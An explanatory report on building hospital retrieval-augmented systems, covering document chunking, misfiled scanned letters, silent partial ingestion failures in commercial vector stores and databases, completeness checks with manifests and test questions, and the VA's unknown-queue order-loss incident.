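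The most direct clinical comparison of splitting methods used only 30 questions, all about recovery from nose surgery. In *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025) put these questions to systems at the Mayo Clinic that differed only in how they split text. The baseline used chunks of up to 1,000 characters with an overlap of 100. The "adaptive" method started a new chunk when the subject changed or the chunk reached 500 words. Doctors rated 87% of the adaptive system's answers as accurate, compared with 50% of the baseline's.

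Those percentages appear to include partly accurate answers. Judging by the average ratings, 2.37 and 1.63 out of 3, about 15 of the 30 adaptive answers earned full marks, compared with about 4 of the baseline's. The adaptive chunks also had short machine-written headings and could be about three times as long as the baseline's, so the better boundaries may explain only part of the gain. *Breaking It Down* (2025) also reports better search results with variable-length chunks than with fixed ones, but it tested them on questions about biomedical research papers, which are quite unlike patient records.

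Retrieving more chunks can partly make up for a bad split. Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*, split a hepatitis C guideline into paragraphs and had four experts judge the answers to 15 questions. Accuracy was 81.7% when the model received one paragraph and 91.7% when it received ten, a difference of six judgements out of 60.

Developers have not settled on a standard chunk size. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes chunks of up to 500 tokens with a 20% overlap. The system in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* retrieves 20 chunks of up to about 2,048 tokens each, or up to roughly 41,000 tokens per question.

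For guidelines, splitting by section is the safer starting point, with overlapping chunks where a long section has to be divided. The software should keep each table whole or repeat its column headings in every part. It should also copy the document's title, date and section heading onto each chunk, along with the patient's identifier if the document is a record. It should copy these word for word, because a model that writes new headings can introduce errors.

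### Letters filed under the wrong patient

When a hospital scans a letter from elsewhere, software may read the patient's number from the page and use it to choose the record. If the software misreads a digit and the resulting number belongs to someone else, the letter goes into that person's record. A search limited to the right patient will then miss the letter, while a search of the other person's record may return the first patient's allergies or diagnosis. The letter's text may be transcribed perfectly, so comparing it with the scan will not reveal the error unless someone also checks whose record it is in.

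Some numbers include a check digit that catches most misreadings. For the ten-digit NHS number used in England, a program multiplies the first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, then adds the results. It divides the sum by 11 and subtracts the remainder from 11 to get the last digit. For 943 476 5919, the sum is 299 and the remainder is 2, so the last digit should be 9, which it is. If OCR reads the first 4 as a 9, the sum becomes 344 and the last digit should be 8, so the program can reject the number.

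This method catches any single wrong digit, but not a valid number that belongs to someone else. For example, a newborn's letter may also contain the mother's number, or a clerk may scan two patients' letters as one file. The software should therefore require the name and date of birth to match as well, and check them on every page of a scan that might contain more than one letter.

Structured messages can go to the wrong patient's record too. Two hospitals may each have a patient numbered 48213, so HL7 and FHIR provide a place to record which organisation issued each number. A converter that keeps only the number may merge two people's records.

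### Checking the extracted text

One practical check is to run two different extraction tools on the same page and compare the details that matter most:

1. The software lists every number with its unit, every comparison sign and every negative word, such as "not", "no" or "avoid", from each output.
2. It matches the two lists by page and position, and by row and column in tables.
3. It ignores harmless differences, such as 1,250 and 1250.
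4. It sends any other difference to a reviewer, along with an image of that part of the page.

If each tool misreads one number in 1,000, a reviewer would have to check at most about 80 numbers across the 100 kidney-dosing documents. Both tools will sometimes misread the same number, for example because its decimal point is faint, and this is more likely if they share an underlying model.

A language model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer. Doulcet and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to choose the better of two extractions. When both contained errors, it chose the one with the more serious error in 29% of comparisons.

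The errors in PureDocBench suggest some checks that take less work. Comparing the amount in words with the amount in figures would have caught the wrong shipping total, and adding up the charges would have exposed the missing total in the medical bill. Reading a second image of the page might have caught the false 112%. For clinical documents, software can also check that the last line on the page appears in the output and that each table row has the expected number of cells. It can flag a dose outside the drug's usual range, but it will miss a wrong dose within that range.

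### What to do with a malformed record

When a check fails, the hospital can respond in one of four ways.

| Response | Suitable case | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The sender can correct the message and send it again | Nobody resends it, and the document stays missing |
| Repair | The fault has only one possible correction | A guess enters the store as fact |
| Quarantine | A dose, a negation or the patient's identity is in doubt | The document waits for weeks while clinicians need it |
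| Admit with a warning | Most of a letter is legible and a clinician may need it today | The warning does not reach the person who reads the answer |

Software can safely repair a known encoding fault, such as "µ" read as "m" in a font identified in the file, but correcting a suspicious dose is unsafe. If "25 mg" appears where 2.5 mg is expected, the decimal point may be missing, or the sentence may concern a different drug. The software should save the original file and log each repair so that staff can undo it.

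For reference documents, quarantine is the best default, because one wrong dose can reach every user and the hospital can usually get a better copy from the publisher. Patient records need more judgement, because holding back a whole discharge letter over one smudged paragraph could hide an allergy recorded elsewhere in it. If the patient's identity is certain, the system can admit the legible parts with a warning about the gap and a link to the scan. Every chunk from that letter has to carry the warning, because the model receives chunks and may never receive a note attached to the file. If the patient's identity is uncertain, the letter should stay in quarantine, however legible it is.

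Each quarantined document needs a named reviewer and a deadline, and urgent results should come first. Until the review is complete, the system should notify users that a guideline on the subject or a document for the patient's record is awaiting review.

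## Writing to the index without losing documents

The software sends thousands of requests to other computers to embed the chunks of a large store and write them to the index, and some of these requests can fail. The result is a partial ingest, after which searches cannot find some documents or parts of them. This is often a silent failure, which means that it raises no error and the system still appears to work.

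### How a run loses the kidney guidelines

The invented hospital's program processes its 100 batches one at a time, requesting the embeddings for each batch and then writing the chunks. Batch 62 holds the 100 documents on dosing in kidney disease. When the program reaches it, the embedding service is overloaded and rejects the request. Three retries within ten seconds also fail. The developer did not want one bad file to stop an overnight run, so the program logs a warning and continues with batch 63. The other batches succeed, and the last line of the log is "completed".

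That line means only that the program reached the end of its list. The store holds 9,900 of the 10,000 documents, and the missing 100 include every document on kidney dosing. A clinician who asks about an anticoagulant in kidney failure may now receive the ordinary dose.

Sorting the documents by specialty made this loss worse. If the hospital had shuffled them, a failed batch would have removed one kidney document on average, and the remaining 99 kidney documents might have contained some of the same information. However, shuffling does not reduce the number of lost documents, and it makes the loss harder to notice.

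Long runs make some failure likely. If each batch has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 100 fails is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

If the program retries each failed batch once, and the retry also has a 1% chance of failing, the figure drops to about 1%. Real failures are rarely independent, because an overloaded service will probably still be overloaded a second later. Microsoft's *Index large data sets in Azure AI Search* therefore recommends exponential backoff, in which the program waits longer after each failure. Five waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds add up to 31 seconds, which is enough to outlast a brief overload but not a ten-minute outage.

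### Requests that fail or succeed only in part

If the embedding service refuses a request, the chunks have no embeddings and the program usually has nothing to write. A timeout during the write is harder to interpret, because the database may never have received the chunks, or it may have stored them and its reply was lost. Giving up may leave the chunks missing from the store, while retrying may store two copies of each, and the duplicates can push other passages out of the top-k.

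Running the program again does not always recover a document that timed out. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's service for building searchable indexes, an indexer copies documents into the index. Microsoft warns that if a document exceeds the time limit and the developer has allowed some failures, the indexer also skips that document on later runs. A long dosing handbook could therefore stay missing from the index even though every later run succeeds.

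A database can also accept only part of a batch. It may store 97 of 100 chunks and reject three because they are too large or have an invalid identifier. According to Microsoft's *HTTP status codes*, Azure then replies with code 207, which means some documents succeeded and at least one failed. Many programs treat any code from 200 to 299 as success, so they never read the list of rejected items.

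Indexing may cut off the end of a long document. An Azure indexer extracts at most 32,000 characters per document on the free tier, 64,000 on the basic tier and 4 million on the standard tier. It leaves the rest out of the index, issues a warning and keeps running. On the basic tier, a handbook of 600,000 characters would lose almost nine-tenths of its text, including any kidney-dosing table near the end. If the software embeds only the beginning of a long chunk, the store still holds the full text, but a search for something near the end of the chunk may miss it.

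### Replacing a guideline halfway

Software often replaces version 3 of a guideline with version 4 by deleting the old chunks and then inserting the new ones. If the process stops between these two steps, perhaps because the computer restarts to install an update, the store holds neither version. The stopped process cannot record an error, so its log ends with a successful deletion.

Inserting the new version first avoids this gap, but if the process stops before deleting the old version, both versions remain searchable. The deletion may also fail. Behr (2025), in *Azure Search bulk document deletion via REST API not deleting everything requested*, described a request to delete about 308 documents. Azure marked each deletion as successful, but about 130 were still in the index half an hour later. This is one user's unconfirmed report, but a hospital can easily test for the same fault by looking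 up the identifiers of deleted chunks.

### Text without an embedding

A chunk's text can enter the database without its embedding. The document then appears in the store's list, and a keyword search may find it, but a search by embedding cannot. Azure's documentation describes several ways in which this could happen:

- If a processing step lacks a required input, Azure skips it with a warning, and the step produces no output. When the skipped step is the one that creates embeddings, the text has none.
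- When a developer adds a field to an existing index, older documents have an empty value there until the next refresh, according to Microsoft's *Drop and rebuild an index in Azure AI Search*. A new embedding field would be empty for every document already in the store.
- If the program and the index spell a field's name differently, even only in a capital letter, content can be missing although the system returns a success code, as Microsoft notes in its troubleshooting advice.

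*post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) describes an open-source retrieval system that checks for a more extreme version of this fault. The system stores its data in a PostgreSQL database, which needs an extension to handle embeddings. If the extension is missing when the system creates a table, the table has no embedding column. Writes still succeed, but every similarity search returns nothing. The system therefore checks at the start that each table has an embedding column of the expected length, and raises an error if it does not.

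This check takes almost no effort, and any pipeline could include it. It would not have prevented the loss of the kidney documents, because their table was sound and only their embeddings were missing. To catch that failure, a program would also need to reject any chunk with an empty embedding.

### Two embedding models in one index

Embeddings from different models are not comparable, but the index may accept both. A developer might upgrade the model halfway through a load, or the program might switch to a backup model during an outage. The database will normally reject the new embeddings if their length differs from that of the old ones. If the lengths match, it will normally accept them, and the cosine formula will still return a number.

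In the earlier example about beta blockers, the question's embedding was (2, 2, 1), and the chunk on asthma, at (4, 7, 4), scored 0.96. A second model might represent the same chunk as (−4, 1, 8), which also has length 9. Its similarity to the question is then

$$\frac{2\times(-4)+2\times1+1\times8}{3\times9}=\frac{2}{27}\approx0.07$$

The right chunk drops from first place to last, below the one on dressing a leg ulcer. The store still contains every document and every embedding, so counting them would not reveal the problem.

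Rajah's software raises an error by default when the embedding service fails, because substituting locally computed embeddings would corrupt the index in this way. Its length check detects a different model only if that model produces embeddings of a different length. Developers should also store the model's name and version with each embedding and allow only one combination per index.

### What three commercial services report

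A hospital can leave much of this work to a commercial service, but its developers still have to look for failed documents, because these services often accept a file first and process it later. Cloudflare's *Indexing error codes* explains that, in its search product, processing can fail after an upload succeeds, so the error does not appear in the reply to the upload.

In Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases, a finished ingestion job has the status COMPLETE, and separate statistics show whether each document succeeded, according to *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* from Amazon Web Services (AWS). None of the six possible statuses in AWS's *IngestionJobSummary* means "partly complete". The numberOfDocumentsFailed field, described in AWS's *IngestionJobStatistics*, gives the number of failures. If the kidney documents had failed in Bedrock, the job could therefore have ended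 as COMPLETE with 100 in that field.

A developer needs Bedrock's optional logs to find out which files failed. These logs cover only jobs started after someone turns logging on, according to an answer on AWS's user forum under *Can we know which are the exact failed files in AWS Bedorck*. Amazon already uses a clearer status in Amazon Q Business, where a job can end as "Incomplete", according to AWS's *Troubleshooting data source connectors*.

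Azure's indexer has a configurable limit on the number of failures it allows. According to Microsoft's *Monitor indexer status and results in Azure AI Search*, a run can end as "Success" if the number of errors stays below that limit. With a limit of 150, a run that lost all 100 kidney documents would still count as a success. Setting the limit to −1 removes it. Bansal (2026), a user who did this while indexing about 8,000 files, reported that the indexer processed 300 to 350 files per run, began to return errors and then stopped picking up the remaining files.

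OpenAI calls its document stores vector stores. OpenAI's *Retrieve vector store file batch* lists the possible statuses of a batch as in progress, completed, cancelled and failed, with separate counts of files that succeeded and failed. It does not specify which status applies when only some files fail, so it is safer to rely on the counts. A helper function in OpenAI's Node library waits for a batch to finish, but it returns the batch in the same way whether it has completed, failed or been cancelled. A program that only waits for the function to return may therefore continue after a total failure. OpenAI's *File Batches* describes a separate list that gives the reason for each file's failure.

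The services also differ in how soon a search can find a new document.

| Service | Status that can mislead | Where to look for failures | When new text is searchable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases | COMPLETE means that the job has finished | Count of failed documents; optional logs for file names | Sometimes a few minutes after the job ends, unless the database is Amazon Aurora |
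| Azure AI Search, through an indexer | "Success" allows failures below a set limit | Count of failed items and list of errors for the run | After the indexer has written it and Azure has indexed it |
| Azure AI Search, direct upload | 207 resembles success if a program checks only the first digit | Status of each document in the reply | A few seconds after the upload |
| OpenAI vector stores | The waiting function returns normally after a failure | Count of failed files; error for each file in a separate list | When the store's status is "completed" |

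Microsoft's *Add, Update, or Delete Documents (Preview REST API)*, which covers a 2023 preview version, describes the Azure delay. OpenAI defines a "completed" store as one that is ready for use. Because of these delays, a test search immediately after a load may fail even if nothing is wrong. The software should wait and repeat the test before raising an alarm.

### FHIR batches and transactions

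Patient records raise a similar problem before they reach the index. FHIR lets a program send several requests to a server in one message, called a bundle. The sender marks the bundle as a batch or a transaction.

In a batch, the server handles each entry separately. A hospital might send a discharge letter, an allergy record and a prescription together, and the server might reject the prescription because it contains an unknown drug code. The server still stores the other two and returns a list with one result per entry. The overall reply has the success code 200 because the server processed the batch, so a program that checks only this code will miss the rejected prescription.

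In a transaction, the server accepts every entry or none. Because of the faulty drug code, it would reject the letter and the allergy too, and the program would receive an error. Entries in a transaction can also refer to one another, for example when a prescription points to a diagnosis in the same bundle, whereas entries in a batch must not depend on one another.

A transaction suits records that would be misleading if only some of them were saved, such as a new prescription and the cancellation of the one it replaces. A batch is usually better for unrelated documents, because an invalid code in one document should not keep an allergy in another out of the record. Some FHIR servers do not support transactions, so a developer has to check before using them.

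Programs can also use batches to read records. An assistant might request a patient's medications, allergies and laboratory results in one batch and receive an error only for the laboratory results. If it passes the rest to the model without mentioning the failed request, the model may write a summary that appears complete.

Even a successful transaction covers only the FHIR server. The software then has to parse, embed and index the new records, and any of those steps can fail.

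### Faults inside the database

A well-written program can still lose documents if the database has a bug. Xie, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding Bugs in Vector Database Management Systems*, examined 1,671 corrections to 15 open-source databases that store and search embeddings, and confirmed 1,463 separate bugs. Of these, 57.3% made the software behave incorrectly without crashing, for example by missing search results or returning an invalid status, and 15.1% caused crashes.

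Only 58 of the bugs, or 4%, were in the index. Some of these left the index out of step with the stored data after an update. Almost half of all the bugs were in the code that handles queries, so a search may miss a chunk even though the database holds its text and embedding. The researchers also describe one database that failed to restore its data after a crash and another that could not be recovered after a power cut.

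These figures describe bugs that developers had found and fixed. They do not show how often a hospital would encounter one, and noticeable faults may be overrepresented because people report them more often. The figures do suggest that a hospital should install database updates and check both that known chunks exist and that searches find them.

Splitting the data between two databases can also cause loss. Many systems keep titles, dates and permissions in an ordinary database and embeddings in a specialised one. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating the first and the second. When they kept everything in one PostgreSQL database, the gap was zero, because a single transaction made both changes together.

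A gap of a few milliseconds matters little to a clinician. The test used separate PostgreSQL tables instead of a real specialised database, and the reported gap equals the average time for the whole write. More importantly, the study reports no failed writes. If the second write fails, the gap lasts until somebody repairs it, which could be months later.

A crash can leave the text and its index inconsistent, depending on how the database records changes. PostgreSQL saves each change to a write-ahead log before it treats the change as final, and replays the log after a crash. Liu, Guo and Wang explain in *Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL* (2026) that the common extension pgvector records changes to the text and to the embedding index in this same log, so the database recovers them together. If the log doesn't cover the index, a crash can erase new embeddings from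 memory even though their text is on disk. It can also leave embeddings in the index for text that the database never finished saving.

Using the shared log reduces search speed. Liu and colleagues built a separate index that handled up to 4.2 times as many searches per second as pgvector when both ran in memory. To keep the index consistent, they store a small list of its entries, which the log protects, and use that list to repair the index after a crash. Recovery took about 20 milliseconds, compared with more than 4 seconds in their earlier version. A store of 10,000 guidelines is unlikely to need the extra speed, so keeping its text and embeddings in one database is the simpler and safer choice. A hospital indexing millions of patient records might reasonably choose a separate index.

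### Making each step safe to repeat

Almost every remedy for a partial failure involves running a step again. This is safe only if the step is idempotent, meaning that running it twice leaves the same result as running it once.

An ingestion program usually gives each chunk a stable identifier built from the document's number, its version and the chunk's position. If the program writes the same chunk again, the new copy replaces the old one. With random identifiers, each attempt would add a duplicate. If a guideline had 40 chunks and a better splitting method produces 37, the program also has to delete chunks 38 to 40, which would otherwise remain in the index.

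A hash of the content shows which chunks have changed, so the program can re-embed only those. Prajapati (2026) tested this method in *LiveVectorLake* on 100 synthetic documents with five versions each. Each update reprocessed 10% to 15% of the content, compared with 85% to 95% under a standard method that re-embeds changed documents in full. The test was small and ran on a laptop, but the saving would probably hold wherever most of a document stays the same between versions.

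Two details of that design would be unsafe in a clinical store. First, it uses a hash of the text alone as the chunk's identifier, so identical paragraphs get the same identifier. If two patients' records both contain the paragraph "No known drug allergies", deleting it from one record could remove it from the other. Adding the document's number to the identifier solves this. Second, the software ignores capitalization when it computes the hash, so it would not detect a correction from "5 MU" (million units) to "5 mU" (thousandths of a unit).

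The program should also wait until the database confirms the write before saving the hash. If it saves the hash first and the write then fails, the next run will find a matching hash and skip the document as unchanged. Rajah's software avoids this problem by keeping each chunk's hash in the same database row as its text and embedding.

The program saves a checkpoint after each finished batch, so that a run that stops at batch 80 does not have to restart from the beginning. It should record a separate result for every batch, because a program that records only the highest number reached will have "100" at the end of the hospital's run and never return to batch 62.

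Items that still fail after several attempts should go to a queue, with the error message and the number of attempts. This lets the run continue without losing track of the failed items. Somebody has to read the queue, because an unread queue is no better than the warning in the hospital's log. The program should not report "completed" until the queue is empty. A time limit on retries is also useful. Rajah describes an earlier run that spent 38 minutes retrying during an outage and produced nothing.

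When data is stored in two databases, Prajapati's design writes to the permanent archive first and then to the search index. If the second write fails, the software marks the archive record as unfinished, and a regular clean-up job handles it later. The paper's sample code writes in the opposite order, which would lose that protection, so anyone adapting the code should follow the order in the description.

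### Building the new index beside the old one

Even safe steps leave a store in a mixed state while they run, with some guidelines updated and others not. A hospital can avoid exposing users to this by building a complete new index while the old one remains in service:

1. The software creates an empty index with its own version number and a record of the embedding model.
2. It loads every current document into the new index, retries failures and queues whatever still fails. Users continue to search the old index.
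3. It checks the new index for completeness and runs test questions, including one on kidney dosing.
4. If the checks pass, it redirects searches to the new index. Many databases provide an alias for this, a fixed name that can point to either version. The software must switch the model that embeds questions at the same moment.
5. It keeps the old index for a set period, in case staff need to switch back.

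With this method, the failure of batch 62 would have done no harm. The new index would have failed its check, and clinicians would have kept using the old store or, on a first installation, their usual references.

A reference store needs only modest space and processing. If each of the 10,000 documents produces 40 chunks, the index holds 400,000 embeddings. At 1,024 four-byte numbers each, they take up about 1.6 gigabytes. A service that embeds 100 chunks per second would finish in a little over an hour. A large collection of patient records could need hundreds of times as much space and processing, and new results would arrive throughout the build.

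Documents that arrive during the build must go into both indexes, or they will disappear at the switch. Withdrawals must also apply to both, because switching back could otherwise restore a retracted paper. An urgent drug warning cannot wait for a full rebuild, so the hospital needs a way to add single documents to the index in use, with the same checks on a smaller scale. A change of embedding model always justifies a full rebuild, because it makes every existing embedding unusable.

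### Stopping a failed run or serving what arrived

Stopping at the first failure is simple and makes the fault obvious, but it also makes large loads easy to interrupt. Under the earlier assumption of a 1% failure rate per batch, 63% of runs would stop before the end. One unreadable file could delay thousands of sound documents, some with important safety updates. Staff who face this every week may raise the number of permitted failures until the run passes.

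Serving whatever documents arrived gives clinicians most of the material sooner, but they cannot see which part is missing. An overall threshold does not protect them, because the hospital's store would have passed a 99% requirement with no kidney guidelines in it. Rajah's software skips and reports any chunk from which it cannot extract usable facts. It stops the run only if every chunk fails, so the loss of one specialty would not stop it.

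For reference documents, the best compromise is to let the run continue but withhold the new index until every clinical subject is complete. The hospital's program would finish the other 99 batches, retry the kidney batch later and switch to the new index only when that batch succeeded. If the new index is needed urgently, the system should decline questions about kidney dosing and explain that the guidelines are unavailable. This can miss questions that name a drug without mentioning that the patient has kidney disease.

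The system usually cannot withhold a patient's records until all of them have arrived. A doctor in an emergency department needs the allergies and medications that have arrived, even if the imaging reports have not. The system should provide what it has and name the missing source beside the answer. A general notice that records may be incomplete is much less useful, because it would appear on every patient's summary and doctors would soon ignore it.

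## Checking that an ingest is complete

The invented hospital's program logged "completed" although 100 kidney documents were missing, so a completeness check needs evidence from outside that program. This evidence is usually a manifest, which lists every document that should be in the store, along with each document's version and content hash. Reconciliation means comparing the manifest with what a search can retrieve and explaining every difference.

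The manifest has to come from the source, such as a publisher's catalogue or the hospital's register of approved guidelines. If software builds it from the folder of downloaded files, a document that never arrived will be missing from both the manifest and the store, and the check will pass. The same can happen with patient records. At Saint-Luc, a list drawn from the hospital's FHIR implementation might have omitted the same pathology results that the assistant was missing. The laboratory's own count of issued reports would be a better comparison.

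### Counting at each stage

A single total at the end of a run can show that documents are missing, but not where the program lost them. The table gives the counts for the hospital's failed run, at 40 chunks per document.

| Stage | Documents | Chunks | Kidney-dosing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files received | 10,000 | – | 100 |
| Parsed | 10,000 | – | 100 |
| Split | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100 |
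| Embedded | 9,900 | 396,000 | 0 |
| Searchable | 9,900 | 396,000 | 0 |

The drop between splitting and embedding suggests a fault in the embedding service. The overall loss is only 1%, but the count in the last column falls to zero, so the fault is immediately visible when documents are counted by specialty. Counting by specialty requires a subject label for each document in the manifest.

567 Labs' *Appendix D*, part of a guide for developers, includes a short program that records a count at each stage and reports any drop. In its example, the pipeline collects 1,000 documents, parses 985, splits them into 4,200 chunks and indexes 4,198. The program would report the 15 lost documents and the two lost chunks. But it would miss documents lost during splitting, because it compares 985 documents with 4,200 chunks, and the count rises even if 50 documents produce no chunks. Developers should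 therefore count distinct documents as well as chunks at every stage.

Totals can also match by accident. If a retry stores one batch a second time under new identifiers while another batch of the same size fails, the store still holds 10,000 documents. Comparing identifiers and versions one by one avoids this, and software can do it for the whole store in minutes.

### Finding truncated documents

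A count of files treats a document as present if any part of it arrived, so a dosing handbook that an indexer cut short still counts. Content hashes can reveal many such losses, but the software needs a different comparison at each stage:

1. After the download, it compares the file's hash with the one in the manifest, which reveals a broken transfer.
2. After parsing, it cannot use the file's hash, because the extracted text is different data. It checks instead that every page produced text, and then saves a hash of the full text.
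3. After splitting, it joins the chunks again without overlaps or added headings, and compares the result with the saved hash.
4. After writing, it reads each chunk back from the index and compares its hash with the one computed before the write.

A commercial service may do the parsing and splitting, so the hospital sees only the original file and the final chunks. If the chunks carry page numbers, the hospital can still look for pages that have no chunks.

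Reading a chunk back proves that its text is in the database, but not that a search can find it. A chunk with no embedding, or with one from the wrong model, would pass all four checks. The software should therefore also search for one chunk from each document, using the chunk's own text as the query, and check that it appears at or near the top of the results. At the earlier rate of 100 embeddings per second, embedding 10,000 of these queries takes under two minutes.

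An index can also be complete but out of date. 567 Labs suggests a warning when the last update is more than a set number of hours old, 24 by default. This would catch an update job that has stopped, but a run that adds one leaflet resets the time of the last update, even if every new guideline failed. Comparing the indexed version of each document with the current one is more reliable.

### What a random sample can find

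Some checks need a person, such as comparing a stored dose table with the original page. Nobody can do this for a whole store, so reviewers usually take a random sample. If a proportion *p* of the documents is missing or damaged, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of documents are missing from the store, a random sample of 100 source documents has a probability of $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of including at least one of them. A sample of 300 raises this to about 95%, but checking 300 documents at five minutes each takes 25 hours.

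Even if all 300 sampled documents are present, this is only weak evidence that the ingest is complete. It makes a loss of more than 1% unlikely, but the whole kidney batch is only 1% of the store. If only one document is missing, the sample has a 3% chance of including it.

Reviewers are more likely to find missing documents if they sample from each subject. Checking one document from each of the 100 batches is certain to reveal the empty kidney batch, while the random sample, which takes the same effort, reveals it 63% of the time. If half the kidney documents had arrived, checking one per batch would detect the loss only 50% of the time, but a count by subject would still detect it. It makes sense to have software count everything and reviewers check the text of the most dangerous documents.

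### Test questions with known sources

A known-answer test pairs a question with the document that should answer it. For the kidney guideline, a pharmacist might write "What is the apixaban dose in severe kidney failure?" and record the identifier of version 4 and the relevant passage. After every ingest, the software runs the search and checks whether that passage is in the top-k results. It has to check the identifier, because the search will return other chunks even if the right one is missing.

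The search should be tested separately from the model's answer, because the model may give the right dose from memory even when the passage is missing. 567 Labs describes a right answer from the wrong documents as lucky and fragile.

Test questions should use clinicians' ordinary wording, since a question copied from the stored text is much easier to match. Some tests should also check that a particular document is not retrieved. For example, a question about a dose that changed in version 4 of a document should not retrieve version 3.

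Asking one question per subject will detect a subject with no documents but can easily miss a partial loss. If 10 of the 100 kidney documents are missing, a question about one randomly chosen document has a 10% chance of revealing it. Ten questions about different documents raise the chance to about two-thirds.

A hospital can test the feed of patient records to the assistant by keeping a fictitious patient in its records system, with a known allergy and a new laboratory result every morning. If the assistant cannot find the result within a set time, the feed has a fault. This test would not reveal that a real patient's letter is in someone else's record.

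Each of these checks leaves some losses undetected, so a hospital needs several of them.

| Check | Losses it finds | Losses it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of files | A lost batch | Truncated documents; losses offset by duplicates |
| Count by subject | An empty or depleted subject | Truncated documents; documents with the wrong subject label |
| Identifiers and versions | Each missing or outdated document | Documents absent from the manifest; truncated text |
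| Content hashes | Text lost or changed after parsing | Parsing errors; missing embeddings |
| Random sample read by a person | Widespread faults, including parsing errors | Rare losses |
| Test questions | Missing embeddings; passages that rank too low | Documents that no question covers |

### Stricter limits for dangerous gaps

A missing allergy record may lead directly to a harmful prescription, whereas a missing background article usually just delays a doctor, who can see that the answer is thin and look elsewhere. The limits should reflect this difference, and a hospital could start with these.

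| Content | Limit for passing | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | Every entry in the patient's source record is available | Compare the two counts before each answer |
| Drug doses and contraindications | No missing document or page | Several test questions per drug group; a person compares every dose table with the original |
| Recent results | The newest result matches the newest in the laboratory system | Test the feed hourly with the fictitious patient |
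| Background reading | At most 1% missing, with no subject empty | Read a random sample every month |

An empty allergy list can mean that the patient has no allergies or that the request failed. The software should accept "no known allergies" only if the source record contains that statement. Otherwise, it should report that allergy information is unavailable.

### Why reading the answers rarely reveals a gap

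Having doctors or a second language model read a sample of answers may not reveal that documents are missing. A reader can question a wrong dose because it is on the page, but will notice a missing exception only if they already know about it.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in clinical notes that AI software drafts from recorded consultations. A common check on these notes is a language-model judge, which reads the transcript and the note and flags errors. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one planted error, and used 495 in the main test. The flawed note was missing a fact in 293 of these pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202. They tested eight judge designs, which differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether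 it judged each note once or eight times.

When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges rated the flawed note below its clean version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. In real use, a judge has no clean version for comparison. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference chance could explain. Rewording the prompt, adding votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector.

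Detection improved when the researchers replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a list of facts to check. In one method, software extracted the facts from the transcript without seeing the note, graded their importance, and flagged the note if it lacked any critical fact. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. In the other, a single prompt told the model to list the facts and then check them, with more room for reasoning. This caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. When the lost fact was restated elsewhere in the note, the first method caught none of 57 cases and the second caught four.

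How the software combined the individual checks also made a large difference. On a smaller set of notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions. Averaging the same checks into a completeness score caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. A single completeness percentage for a whole document store has the same weakness.

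The study is a preprint, and the researchers' company runs such judges. The main results come from one family of models, with reasoning switched off for the eight basic designs. A Gemini model using one of these designs did better on single notes. It caught about 20% of omissions with a false alarm rate under 4%, but still detected additions and alterations far more reliably. On 261 real notes, false alarms rose to 22.4% for the fact-checking software and 44.2% for the single prompt, so both would need their settings adjusted before use.

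These results concern notes rather than document stores, but a missing document is probably at least as hard to detect by reading answers, because the judges had the full transcript for comparison and someone reading an answer usually has no list of what the store should contain. Doctors may not do much better. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, although they caught other errors at a similar rate.

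A comparison also works only if the reference contains the missing fact. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, examined facts missing from AI-drafted notes of 3,000 visits. A language model attributed 32.9% of the missing facts to information found only in the patient's chart. A judge with only the transcript could not have noticed those gaps. Similarly, a manifest built from downloaded files cannot be used to detect a file that failed to download.

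### The unknown queue at US veterans' hospitals

A health-record system without AI can lose thousands of items while its users see only success messages. In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a new Cerner record system at its medical centre in Spokane. According to the VA inspector general's report *New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), doctors ordering X-rays, follow-up appointments and other services had to choose a location for each order from a list that included locations that could not receive it. If a doctor chose one of these, the software accepted the order as successful and sent it to an "unknown queue" that hospital staff did not know existed.

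Patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled, and four days after the system went live, a radiology technician reported lost orders. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 of them. By June 2021 the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services.

Clinical reviewers at the VA completed 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events. They classed two as major harm, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor, which the VA defines as no injury or extra care. In one of the major cases, a psychiatric follow-up order for a homeless patient at risk of suicide went into the queue, and nobody scheduled the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and was admitted to hospital. The inspector general did not independently verify the VA's data. The VA's deputy secretary objected to counting the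 radiology orders and blamed mainly data-entry errors. The inspector general rejected both points, noting that staff had to deal with every radiology order and that the old system would not have let a doctor sign an invalid one.

A daily comparison of signed orders with those each department received could have exposed the fault without relying on patients to ask. The problem continued after the queue was found, because staff could not produce their own list of its contents until March 2022. In June 2022 a VA official told the inspector general that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspector general's staff had found 522 in it that morning.

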